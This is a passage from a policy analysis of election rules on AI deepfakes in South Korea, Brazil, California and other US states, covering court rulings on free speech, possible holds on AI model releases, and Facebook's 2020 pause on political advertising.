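Since December 2025 the commission has had a 440-member team working on false information and defamation. The team uses a detection program called Aegis, and an official told Korea JoongAng Daily that staff increasingly depend on it because they can't recognise many of the videos by eye. More realistic clips are therefore harder to catch, even though they break the rule more clearly.

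South Korea's interior ministry reported about 92% accuracy for a deepfake detector it developed with the National Forensic Service (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*). If the detector misclassifies about 8% of genuine footage, it would wrongly flag about 800 of 10,000 real campaign clips, so someone still has to check the results.

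Although breaking the ban can carry seven years in prison, the commission usually just asks for illegal posts to be deleted. By 20 May 2026, two weeks before that year's local elections, it had made 8,832 such requests. Over the same campaign it had filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one action against a person for every 250 deletion requests.

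The number of requests doesn't measure how quickly posts came down or how many people had already seen them. In May an AI image appeared to show Cho Kuk, a party leader running for parliament, from behind as he carried shopping through a market. By the time his campaign said it hadn't made the picture, the picture had thousands of views. The commission also has trouble finding material in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app.

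The commission acted on one of the clearest cases of deception that year without using the 90-day ban, which did not begin until 5 March for the June election. Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become a district mayor in Ulsan, posted a fake news report claiming that TIME magazine had chosen him to lead the district. The commission filed a complaint on 9 February for spreading false information with deepfake technology, and he withdrew two weeks later.

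### What the rising numbers measure

According to Ahn, authorities found 388 illegal AI items during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election. The commission had made 10,319 deletion requests for the 2026 local elections by 27 May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. It was making about 210 more a day, and at that rate the total would have reached roughly 11,800 by polling day.

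Part of the 27-fold increase in one year was probably a real rise in fakes. OpenAI launched a much better image generator on 25 March 2025, ten weeks before the presidential vote, and portraits in the cartoon style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli became a craze. The commission cited the craze in its warning to voters as a sign of how easily anyone could now make such images. This is some of the better evidence that a release can increase the number of fakes, though the counts don't isolate the effect of one product from other changes.

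By 2026 the commission was also looking harder, with a far larger operation and new software. In 2024 the ban was new. It took effect on 29 January, 72 days before the vote. The Star's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024) reports that the commission found 129 violations in the first 19 days, or nearly seven a day. If those are part of the 388, it found fewer than five a day after that, although campaigning normally gets busier near the vote. People may have learned about the ban and complied, or the commission may have missed more violations.

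The totals also depend on what counts as one case. A single popular image can produce hundreds of posts. In the commission's first complaint of the 2025 presidential race, the accused allegedly posted images of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times and put ten videos with AI newsreaders on YouTube, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. That one case could add 45 entries to the total. A broad reading of "difficult to distinguish" increases the total further by including crude pictures that fooled hardly anyone.

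Police investigated 26 people for illegal deepfake campaigning in the 2025 election and sent three of them to prosecutors. In the 2026 local elections they investigated 87 and sent 26, according to the final tally in 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. The number of suspects more than tripled, while deletion requests seem to have risen only slightly. But 2026 was the first election in which the police were solely responsible for investigating election crimes, and they assigned 2,096 officers to do so. The 87 deepfake suspects were about 1% of the 8,192 people they investigated. They investigated almost four times as many people for election violence as for deepfakes.

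### Fans, satirists and the constitutional complaint

Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why the commission is interfering with posts made "simply" out of support for a candidate. Some politicians object that AI lowers campaign costs and that nobody can police everything supporters make on their own. Another difficulty is that the 90-day rule applies to any image that looks real enough, whatever its purpose, though the prison-uniform pictures could be jokes, predictions or attempts to convince people that the candidate had been arrested.

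Open Net Korea, a digital-rights group, challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025. It argues that the law punishes the use of a technique whether or not anyone was deceived or harmed. The ban can cover parody, a reconstruction of a real event, or a promotional video that shows better weather than there was on the day. It can also prevent people who fear retaliation from using an invented face to campaign. The group points out that the commission said before the ban existed that it could pursue deceptive deepfakes under the older offence of spreading false information.

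That last argument is the strongest, and the Park case supports it. If the older offence already covers lies, the 90-day ban mainly adds a prohibition on AI material that isn't false.

Supporters can argue that officials can apply such a ban faster than a rule against false clips. To prove that a clip is false, officials have to find out what really happened, while under the ban they need only show that it is realistic, made with AI and meant for campaigning. That could save valuable hours in the last days before a vote. The argument seems much weaker in the eleventh week before an election, when a candidate has plenty of time to answer.

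### Brazil's rules for 2026

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral) runs the country's elections, writes the detailed campaign rules and judges disputes about them. In 2024 it banned deepfakes throughout the campaign, forbidding synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidate, even if that person agrees. A candidate who breaks the rule can lose their registration or their seat. Campaigns could use other AI material if they clearly labeled it, but they didn't have to label picture-quality improvements, logos, or the customary montage that puts a candidate and supporters into one photograph.

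The boundary between a banned deepfake and permitted synthetic content was already causing problems before the 2026 campaign. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, three Brazilian election lawyers, Coura, Liz and Gomes, argue that the rules treat similar material inconsistently. People used to make deepfakes by altering real videos. Generators now produce the same result without one, so the two categories no longer match how people make fakes.

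On 2 March 2026 Brazil's Tribunal Superior Eleitoral unanimously approved new rules for October's general election, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions about its campaign rules. This process was much more open than the one behind India's two-week advisory. *Resolução Nº 23.755* (2026) confirms the extra ban that newspapers reported. From 72 hours before the end of voting until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. The ban applies "even if labelled", and the content doesn't have to be false or realistic, so the ban as worded covers even an obvious AI cartoon of a candidate.

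Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rules, wrote that the aim was to prevent unwanted surprises at the most critical stage of the election. His colleague Dias Toffoli called the ban a "technological silence", according to the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026). The ban avoids the worst problem of an ordinary silence period, because a candidate can still respond to a fake on camera.

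Including the day after the vote in the ban is sensible, since people may publish fakes to discredit the result. But the ban covers only candidates and public figures, so it would miss an AI video of unknown poll workers stuffing ballot boxes. A different article addresses that danger by requiring platforms to remove, without waiting for a court order, false claims that discredit the electronic voting system. That requirement has no end date.

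Brazil's four-day ban adds little protection against deepfakes, which people fear most, because the court had already banned them for the whole campaign. It mainly removes AI content that was previously legal. As in South Korea, the benefit is that the rule is simple to apply. Platforms have to remove both deepfakes and properly labelled animations, so they don't have to decide which one a clip is.

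### What Brazil asks of platforms, posters and chatbots

Platforms must immediately remove material that breaks the AI rules, either on their own initiative or when a court orders it, and they share liability if they fail. Once they know the court has ruled against a post, they must also remove copies without a new order. The court made platforms write compliance plans with measurable targets, and a platform without a plan can't qualify to sell political promotion. These duties give platforms good reason to delete anything doubtful. For some categories, including false claims about voting machines, the new rules entitle users to an explanation and a chance to appeal, but they don't repeat that protection for removals under the four-day ban.

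A judge may also reverse the burden of proof when the person complaining would find it too hard to show that a clip is fake. The person responsible for the clip then has to show how they used AI and that the information is true. This helps a candidate who can't prove that a private conversation never happened. It is harsher on satirists, who can explain how they made a joke but can't prove that it is true.

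Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-expression organisation, welcomed the package's due-process duties for platforms and its explicit ban on fake nude images, but its reservations included the window around the vote.

In an August 2026 ruling on synthetic images, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (2026) reasoned that, under the ordinary rules, courts may intervene when there are signs that synthetic or manipulated content could mislead voters and breaks the transparency rules. That test allows satire that nobody would believe. The four-day ban has no such test, so legal satire could become illegal when the ban starts. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, reports that the rules apply to candidates and parties, which would exempt most amateurs, but the ban itself does not specify which posters it covers.

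The court also made a rule for chatbots that applies at all times. Companies that offer AI systems may not let them rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, even if the user asks. The systems also may not express opinions or favour anyone "directly or indirectly".

This rule fits the persuasion experiments better than a ban on images does, because a chatbot can argue for one candidate without producing anything fake. But it also forbids some useful answers, such as the kind of ranking the voter in Georgia requested by asking ChatGPT which primary candidates were the most libertarian. A chatbot in Brazil could presumably still describe each candidate's policies, although a cautious company may decide that any comparison indirectly favours someone and have its chatbot refuse the question. Artigo 19 nevertheless counted the rule among the improvements.

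### Comparing 90 days with four

| | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the window | 90 days, up to and including election day | 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after |
| AI material banned in the window | Realistic and made for campaigning | New and using a candidate's or public figure's image, voice or statements |
| Outside the window | Legal with a label, unless false | Deepfakes banned; other material legal with a label |
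| Removal | Commission requests deletion | Platforms must act immediately |
| Private chats | Hard for officials to monitor | Exempt, if a person sends the messages by consent |

The famous late fakes in Slovakia, New Hampshire, Buenos Aires and Ireland all appeared within about three days of the vote. A window as short as Brazil's would have covered them all, so South Korea's extra 87 days would have made no difference. A long window makes more sense against a slow campaign, such as a series of AI news bulletins that praise one candidate for two months, but a slow campaign also gives officials time to use the ordinary law on false information.

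Neither country can easily punish a foreigner or someone who hides their identity. South Korea can have anonymous posts deleted if the platform cooperates, but only 26 people's cases reached prosecutors in an election with more than 10,000 deletion requests. Brazil relies less on finding the culprit because it holds platforms responsible for what they leave online. The threat is credible because Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for more than a month in 2024, including on the day of the municipal elections, after the company defied its orders. Both countries' rules are weaker in closed groups, where the Slovak recording partly spread, because South Korean officials struggle to monitor these groups and Brazil's campaign rules mostly don't apply to them.

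No study seems to have isolated the effect of either ban. Official counts can't show it because they include only posts published despite the law, not those people decided against making. A researcher would need an independent sample of posts from before and after the window opens. Brazil's ban is easier to study because it starts on a Thursday, and little else about a campaign changes between that Wednesday and Friday. Cheapfakes, which are made with ordinary editing, also provide a comparison. If AI fakes of candidates fell sharply that Thursday while cheapfakes stayed level, the ban probably worked, but an equal rise in cheapfakes would mean that forgers had switched to ordinary editing.

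### Why neither country restricts model releases

Both countries left AI companies free to launch models during the ban periods. The simplest explanation is that neither country's election authority regulates products. Brazil's electoral court may issue instructions for carrying out election law, and South Korea's election commission supervises campaigning. Many of the models also come from American or Chinese companies that can launch them without either government's approval.

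A content rule also stays current longer than a list of dangerous products would. Brazilian law requires the court to issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year, seven months before the vote. A list written in March could not have named every model available in October, but a ban on AI images of candidates applies whichever model made them, including open-weight models.

South Korea's 2025 election shows that a release hold may not work for an election called at short notice. The Constitutional Court removed President Yoon from office on 4 April, and the country had to elect a successor within 60 days. The 90-day window before the 3 June vote started on 5 March, a month before anyone knew there would be an election. OpenAI released its image generator between 5 March and the court's ruling. No regulator could have delayed that launch for an election that had not been called, but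 the commission could still act against what people posted with it.

A hold would also have stopped uses that nobody objected to. Digital Today (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026, inside the window for the local elections, the broadcaster SBS agreed with OpenAI to use GPT-5.5 in its election-night programme. South Korean law allowed a television station to use a chatbot to explain the vote count, even though it exposed a supporter to prosecution for using AI to make a realistic picture of a candidate buying vegetables.

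## California's 120-day law and free speech limits in the United States

In September 2024 California adopted a law much like South Korea's, AB 2839, which prohibited certain deceptive AI content about elections for 120 days before a vote. After 15 days, on 2 October, a federal judge blocked most of it as a probable violation of the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech from the government. A companion law, AB 2655, put duties on large platforms and failed in 2025 for a different reason. Neither law dealt with releases of AI models, but the litigation is a useful guide to what would happen if an American state ordered a company to delay one.

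### The Harris parody and the two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice says she is "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account of the case by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video on X and said such videos should be illegal. He signed both bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day. The satirical site The Babylon Bee, the lawyer and commentator Kelly Chang Rickert, X and the video platform Rumble later brought their own challenges.

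AB 2839 covered audio and visual media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It banned knowingly distributing a clip of a candidate saying or doing something they hadn't, if the clip was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The law also covered fakes about election officials and voting equipment that could falsely undermine confidence in the result, and the ban on those lasted until 60 days after the vote. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves, and satirists could post parodies, but only with a disclaimer. Anyone who received a prohibited clip could sue the person who made it or anyone who reposted it.

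The 120-day window applied before every election in the state. In 2026, the June primary and the November general election alone would have kept it in effect for about eight months. For fakes about election officials and voting machines, it would have lasted from early February until the end of the year.

AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. During the same 120 days, they had to remove deceptive election content within 72 hours of a report, and they had to label some other material.

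### Why the platform law failed

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. At a hearing on 5 August 2025, Judge John Mendez ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230. He said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. His written judgment, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (Mendez, 2025), permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and Rumble. Because he decided the case on Section 230, he didn't need to rule on whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

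California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, argues that AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers of other people's posts and replaces the platforms' editorial judgment with the state's. The platforms and creators filed their briefs in March 2026, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

An AI company can't count on the same protection. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot's answer comes at least partly from the company's own model. No appeals court seems to have decided whether that answer is provided by the user, the company or both.

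### Strict scrutiny, step by step

When a law singles out speech for its content, American courts apply *strict scrutiny*, a test that few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same purpose. A city can limit the volume of loudspeakers more easily, because that rule applies whatever the speaker says.

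Both sides agreed that this was the right test for AB 2839, which Mendez struck down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) on 29 August. The law applied only to false content on certain topics. It also favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. California could have avoided this by banning flattering deepfakes too, as South Korea does, but the law would then have restricted even more speech.

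California argued that the fakes belonged to categories of speech that the First Amendment has never fully protected, such as fraud and defamation. Lying alone isn't one of those categories. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court sided with a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, and defamation law normally lets only the person defamed sue. AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and let almost anyone sue.

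The state did meet the first part of the test. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes threaten it, citing the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and the state's expert evidence.

California lost because the law was not narrowly tailored. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could have covered only lies about when, where and how to vote, or only false speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. It could have let only harmed candidates sue. It could also have relied on *counter-speech*, or answering false statements with true ones. The state's expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for counter-speech to work. The plaintiffs' expert replied that crowdsourced fact-checks on X and answers from Grok were already countering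 deepfakes on a large scale.

The second expert's evidence looks optimistic, given Grok's own errors about ballot deadlines in 2024 and the trouble Slovak fact-checkers had reaching people who had heard the Šimečka recording. The existing lawsuits Mendez listed are also slow, and winning damages two years later wouldn't change the election result for a candidate.

But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the government. California had to show that the alternatives would fail, and its two experts disagreed. This burden matters for nearly every measure in this field because the evidence on AI and elections is thin. A legislature in another country might act as a precaution when the evidence is uncertain, but an American court will usually strike down a law because of that uncertainty.

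### Why labels didn't save the law

Courts are suspicious of mandatory labels, even though they seem milder than a ban, because they force people to say something they wouldn't have chosen to say. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". AB 2839's disclaimer also had to be so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many of Kohls's videos.

California suggested dropping the size requirement and keeping the rest. With the ban gone, the law would oddly have required labels on satire but not on serious deceptions.

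Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate promising open borders might lose her some votes and win her others, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her "electoral prospects". The state's lawyer took no position when he asked whether the Harris parody broke the law.

The judge's order stops California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert, and doesn't mention anyone else. Other people could still face a lawsuit under the law, although they could cite his reasoning in their defence. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists no separate appeal over AB 2839.

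### Editorials and polling places

The length of the window played little part in Mendez's reasoning, and an old Supreme Court case suggests that even a much shorter ban would not survive. On election day in November 1962, James Mills, the editor of the Birmingham Post-Herald, published an editorial urging voters to adopt a new form of city government. Alabama prosecuted him under a law against soliciting votes on election day. The state argued that the ban protected voters from last-minute accusations that nobody had time to answer.

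In Mills v. Alabama (1966), the Supreme Court struck down Alabama's ban on election-day campaigning as applied to editorials. The Court pointed out that the law let people make accusations the day before, when the other side had only hours to respond, and then made it a crime to reply on election day. Slovakia's silence period caused the same problem in 2023. Because Alabama's one-day ban failed, a state could hardly defend a rule like Brazil's, which lasts four days and covers even true and labelled content.

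Burson v. Freeman (1992) is one of the few cases in which a restriction on political speech survived strict scrutiny. Tennessee banned campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to three, and the main opinion relied on a long history of voter intimidation and fraud at the polls. The zone was also small, so campaigners could still hand out leaflets across the street or say the same thing on the radio, whereas a ban on AI content before an election applies wherever the speaker is.

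Limits on speech must be clear even inside the polling place. In Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky (2018), the Court struck down a ban on wearing anything "political" while voting, because election workers had no workable way to decide what counted as political. In the same decision, the Court said it didn't doubt that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

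A law of that kind would cover the New Hampshire robocall if the caller meant to mislead people about how voting worked. It wouldn't cover the Slovak recording, which made a false accusation against a politician. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a short ban that applies only to knowingly deceptive deepfakes. A state could try to argue that the Mills ruling doesn't apply to such a ban, because Mills's editorial was an honest opinion.

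### Other states' laws

By 2025 at least 28 states had passed laws on political deepfakes, and most of these laws rely on labels. Challengers have won in three of the four states below, and no court has decided the free-speech question in the fourth.

| Law | When it applies | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before a vote, and 60 days after for some content | Struck down, August 2025 |
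| California, AB 2655 | The same period | Blocked for X and Rumble under Section 230, August 2025; state appealed |
| Hawaii | From February of each even-numbered year to the general election | Struck down, January 2026 |
| Montana | 60 days before a vote | Found to violate the First Amendment, September 2026 |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and during the voting period before an election | Still enforceable |

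The Hawaii ruling is the most worrying for other states, because Hawaii let people post any deceptive AI advertisement as long as they labelled it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes Judge Shanlyn Park's reasoning. She too thought that counter-speech and public education were less restrictive than the law. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people recognise political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban, which the Supreme Court doesn't accept as a justification.

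Park also noted the plaintiffs' point that Hawaii already prohibits knowingly false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about the time and place of voting. A rule like that would cover the fake Macri and Connolly videos, which both announced withdrawals, whether or not they were made with AI. Hawaii's label had to match the size of the largest text in a video and stay on screen throughout, so the decision doesn't settle whether a small, simple label would be constitutional.

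Montana's case began when Dan Bartel, a former state senator, sent out campaign mailers with altered pictures of three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). His lawyers, who also represent Kohls, reported in *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) that on the eve of the hearing the state's regulator called the mailers satire and said it would dismiss the complaints. Bartel's political committee won in court anyway the following month (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The case illustrates how vague these laws are in practice, because the two sides disagreed about whether the pictures were obvious exaggeration or false evidence of what the candidates believed.

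Minnesota's law, one of the strictest, makes it a crime to share a deepfake intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024, but it has survived so far for procedural reasons. The trial judge found that Kohls couldn't sue, because videos labelled as parody didn't meet the law's definition of a deepfake. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend the law for Franson, who had waited 16 months after it passed before asking.

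X's separate challenge has also stalled. In December 2025, a judge ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, according to FindLaw. X amended its complaint, and Minnesota asked the court to dismiss that too, arguing that X still hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). These setbacks don't show that the law is constitutional.

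The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws, with little effect so far on those covering elections. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a judge. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules for AI in elections and no consensus among the states.

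### If a state ordered a company to wait

No court appears to have ruled on an order to delay an AI model's release because of an election. A company challenging such an order would argue that releasing a model is speech. The state would answer that it is conduct, like putting a new drug or car on the market, which governments regulate all the time.

Earlier cases about computer code support both sides. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the government couldn't make a mathematician get a licence before publishing encryption software. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new one. Two years later, in Universal City Studios v. Corley, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea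 it expressed.

An open-weight model's files are closer to the DVD program, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. A closed model is harder to describe as a publication, because the company keeps the files and sells access. Its answers look much more like speech, but courts haven't settled that either. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

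The people who would use the model also have speech rights. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, even though ink and paper express nothing by themselves. A state that kept a video generator from satirists for five weeks before an election could face a similar argument.

The state's reason for the order may matter more than how a court classifies the model. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court applied a test less demanding than strict scrutiny because Congress's justification, that China could collect Americans' data, was unrelated to what people said on TikTok. A state could justify a hold in the same way if it were based on a model's ability to write computer viruses. The state would struggle to do so for a hold that begins five weeks before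 an election and ends after the count, because those dates show that the hold's only purpose is to stop people from saying certain things to voters.

An ordered hold would also look like a *prior restraint*, an order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, because the public never gets to hear the speech and judge it. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said a licensing system needs a quick decision and prompt review by a court, with the burden of proof on the censor. India's permission rule of 2024, which had no procedure or deadline, would have failed this test. Even under a careful system, a five-week hold before an election would run its full length if the courts took six weeks to rule it illegal.

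Even if a court treated the hold as an ordinary product rule with a side effect on speech, the state would still have to show that the harm was real and that the hold would directly and materially reduce it. This requirement is close to the marginal-risk test. A company could clone the governor's voice in court, using a laptop and free software, to argue that the delay would not prevent such fakes.

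The best current test of a rule aimed at AI tools is another Minnesota law, unrelated to elections. Since August 2026 the state has barred websites and apps from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people. xAI called the law "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", according to The Next Web's *Judge denies xAI’s bid to block Minnesota’s ban on nudify apps*. The Justice Department supported the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

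Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI nudification. He emphasised the undisputed harm from nudified images and xAI's delay of nearly three months before suing, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

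If Minnesota's law survives, states will have more reason to think they can require guardrails. It would give less support for a release hold, because a hold would block every use of a new model, while Minnesota forbids only one narrow use of a tool. Political satire also has far stronger protection than sexual images made without the subject's consent.

A company that chooses to delay a release faces none of these problems, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. OpenAI needed no approval to withhold Sora in 2024, and nobody could have sued it for censorship. But the Constitution also limits how officials can pressure a company in private. In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. An American regulator who raised concerns with a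 company already under investigation, as the European Commission did with X in 2024, might have to explain in court why that wasn't a threat.

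## The pause on political advertising on Facebook in 2020

Facebook voluntarily restricted political ads twice around the 2020 presidential election. It refused new political ads for the last week of the campaign, then stopped running all political ads once the polls closed. It expected the second restriction to last about a week but kept it for four months. Neither restriction involved AI, but they are the best-studied example of a technology company limiting a product because of an election date, partly because researchers were already running a large experiment on the same ads.

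### How a week became four months

Facebook announced the first restriction in September 2020, in *New Steps to Protect the US Elections*. From 27 October it accepted no new ads about "social issues, elections or politics", but ads that at least one user had already seen could continue. Bolden (2020), in *Facebook’s Election Advertising Restrictions*, records that Facebook wanted to help the public scrutinise ads in the final week. This reasoning resembles Suleyman's worry about deepfakes appearing late in a campaign.

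The second restriction began on 4 November and also covered old ads. Facebook wanted to "reduce opportunities for confusion or abuse" after the vote. Its product lead for political advertising, Sarah Schiff, said the pause would probably last about a week, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Facebook Will Temporarily Ban All Political and Issue Advertising*. On 11 November, with Trump disputing his defeat, Facebook told advertisers to expect the pause to last another month. Wagner's *Facebook to lift political ad ban* (2021) reported that the company would accept political ads again on 4 March, 120 days after it had stopped.

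Facebook had set out to prevent confusion about the result, but the confusion lasted longer than planned. An AI company that had promised to hold back a video generator "until after the election" would have had the same problem that November, because a fake video of officials destroying ballots could still have done damage after voting ended. A company can announce a fixed end date instead, but then it has to be willing to release the product during a dispute over the result.

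### Ads blocked by mistake

On the first day of the first restriction, Facebook's automated systems blocked thousands of ads that campaigns had submitted in time. Joe Biden's campaign said the disruption had probably cost it more than $500,000 in donations, according to Fortune (2020). His digital director said it was unclear whether Facebook was giving Trump an unfair advantage. Axios' *Technical glitch in Facebook's ad tools creates political firestorm* (2020) reported that Facebook blamed a technical glitch and denied any partisan motive. Facebook also said the problems had affected both parties.

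The best account of what happened to campaigns comes from Brennen and Perault (2021), two researchers at Duke University who interviewed 22 people, mostly strategists and candidates. A consultant at a large Democratic agency told them that as many as 70% of its ads had problems. Facebook rejected one ad for a gay candidate under its rule against advertising mail-order brides. The interviewees who had problems said Facebook fixed them within 48 hours, which is still a large part of a campaign's last week. But Fortune reported on the eve of the vote that the company didn't expect to restore some other ads in time.

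Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still makes mistakes of this kind, though the recent ones involved content moderation rather than an ad freeze. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that in autumn 2026 the Brazilian president's campaign and a Florida Senate candidate, among others, faced restrictions that Meta attributed to errors in its systems.

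Delaying a model's release carries less risk of this sort, because nobody has built a campaign around a product that isn't out yet. Facebook's pause more closely resembles switching off something people already use, as Stability AI did with political images before the 2024 vote.

### The Georgia runoffs

Georgia held runoffs for both its Senate seats on 5 January 2021, and the results decided which party controlled the Senate. Facebook's pause was in force when those campaigns began, and Google had a similar one. The Democrats' Senate campaign committee called the bans "unacceptable voter suppression", according to NBC News' *Even with Georgia runoff, Facebook and Google continue their bans*. The two Democratic candidates complained that the bans would keep people from learning how to register and request absentee ballots.

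Both Democrats were challengers. In Campaigns & Elections' *Facebook Extends Ad Ban, Which Has Dems Worried About Georgia Runoffs*, Mark Jablonowski, who ran a Democratic advertising firm, argued that stopping campaigns from reaching voters "inherently helps those already in power". A Republican strategist quoted in the article also expected the ban to hurt the Democrats, because they had relied on Facebook for small donations and needed to get Biden's voters back to the polls.

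Schiff (2020), in *An Update on the Georgia Runoff Elections*, said that after hearing from experts and advertisers across the political spectrum, Facebook would allow ads about the runoffs aimed at Georgians from 16 December, two days after early in-person voting began. The candidates had gone without Facebook ads for six of the nine weeks between the two elections. Campaigns and partisan groups then spent millions of dollars on Facebook in two or three weeks, according to The Markup's *In Georgia, Facebook’s Changes Brought Back a Partisan News Feed* (2021). On the day of the runoffs, Facebook put Georgia back under the national pause.

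The Democrats won both seats despite the pause, but we can learn little from the result about how much the pause hurt them. A company planning to hold a release around an election should still expect that another election, even in the same country, may begin before the hold ends.

### Who bore the cost

Brennen and Perault found little evidence that the bans reduced misinformation. The last-week rule was supposed to give fact-checkers time to examine ads, but they rarely examined ads. The researchers searched a large archive of fact-checks from the final month of the campaign and found nine that mentioned advertising, none of which assessed an ad on Facebook. The rule may have made scrutiny harder, because campaigns rushed in the days before the deadline to upload every ad they might want to use.

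Outsiders also had trouble checking whether Facebook enforced the rule. Bolden found ads in Facebook's public archive that had start dates after the cut-off. They were probably older ads with a new budget or audience, but the archive offered no way to confirm this.

The rule changed what honest campaigns could say. Campaigns had to upload their ads a week early, when an ad announcing that today was the last day to vote would have been false, and Facebook rejected false information about voting. Several Democratic strategists told Brennen and Perault that they ran vaguer ads instead of risking a rejection. Anyone could still post a false claim without buying an ad. Small campaigns often reply to such posts with ads because they have few followers, but they couldn't place new ads in the last week.

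Wally White, a Democrat who ran for the North Carolina Senate, spent $2,268 on about 65 Facebook ads. His opponent, one of the state's most powerful politicians, raised more than 100 times as much money and had nearly 130,000 Facebook followers to White's 220. White said he would not have known about the deadline if a nonprofit hadn't told him. Large campaigns prepared spare sets of ads and hired people who could move money to other kinds of advertising. Nobody has shown that the restriction reduced White's vote, and he was very likely to lose anyway, but his case illustrates how small campaigns can have more trouble than large ones when a company changes its rules shortly before an election.

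There are reasons to be cautious about the Duke findings. Thirteen of the interviewees were Democrats and only six were Republicans, and most made their living from campaigns. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, Google political ad bans not effective, researchers say* notes that Perault had been a public policy director at Facebook. The spending data are also incomplete, because federal records leave out most of the money that went through agencies. Those records show spending on Facebook falling 15% between the first and second halves of the campaign's last month, after rising steeply over the same period in 2016 and 2018.

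Eric Goldman and Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, by contrast, thought the bans were worth keeping. They argued in *Why Social Media Companies Should Renew Their Bans on Political Ads* (2020) that the perils of political ads "far outweigh their benefits". Whether that is true depends partly on how the ads affected voters.

### An experiment with 62,000 users

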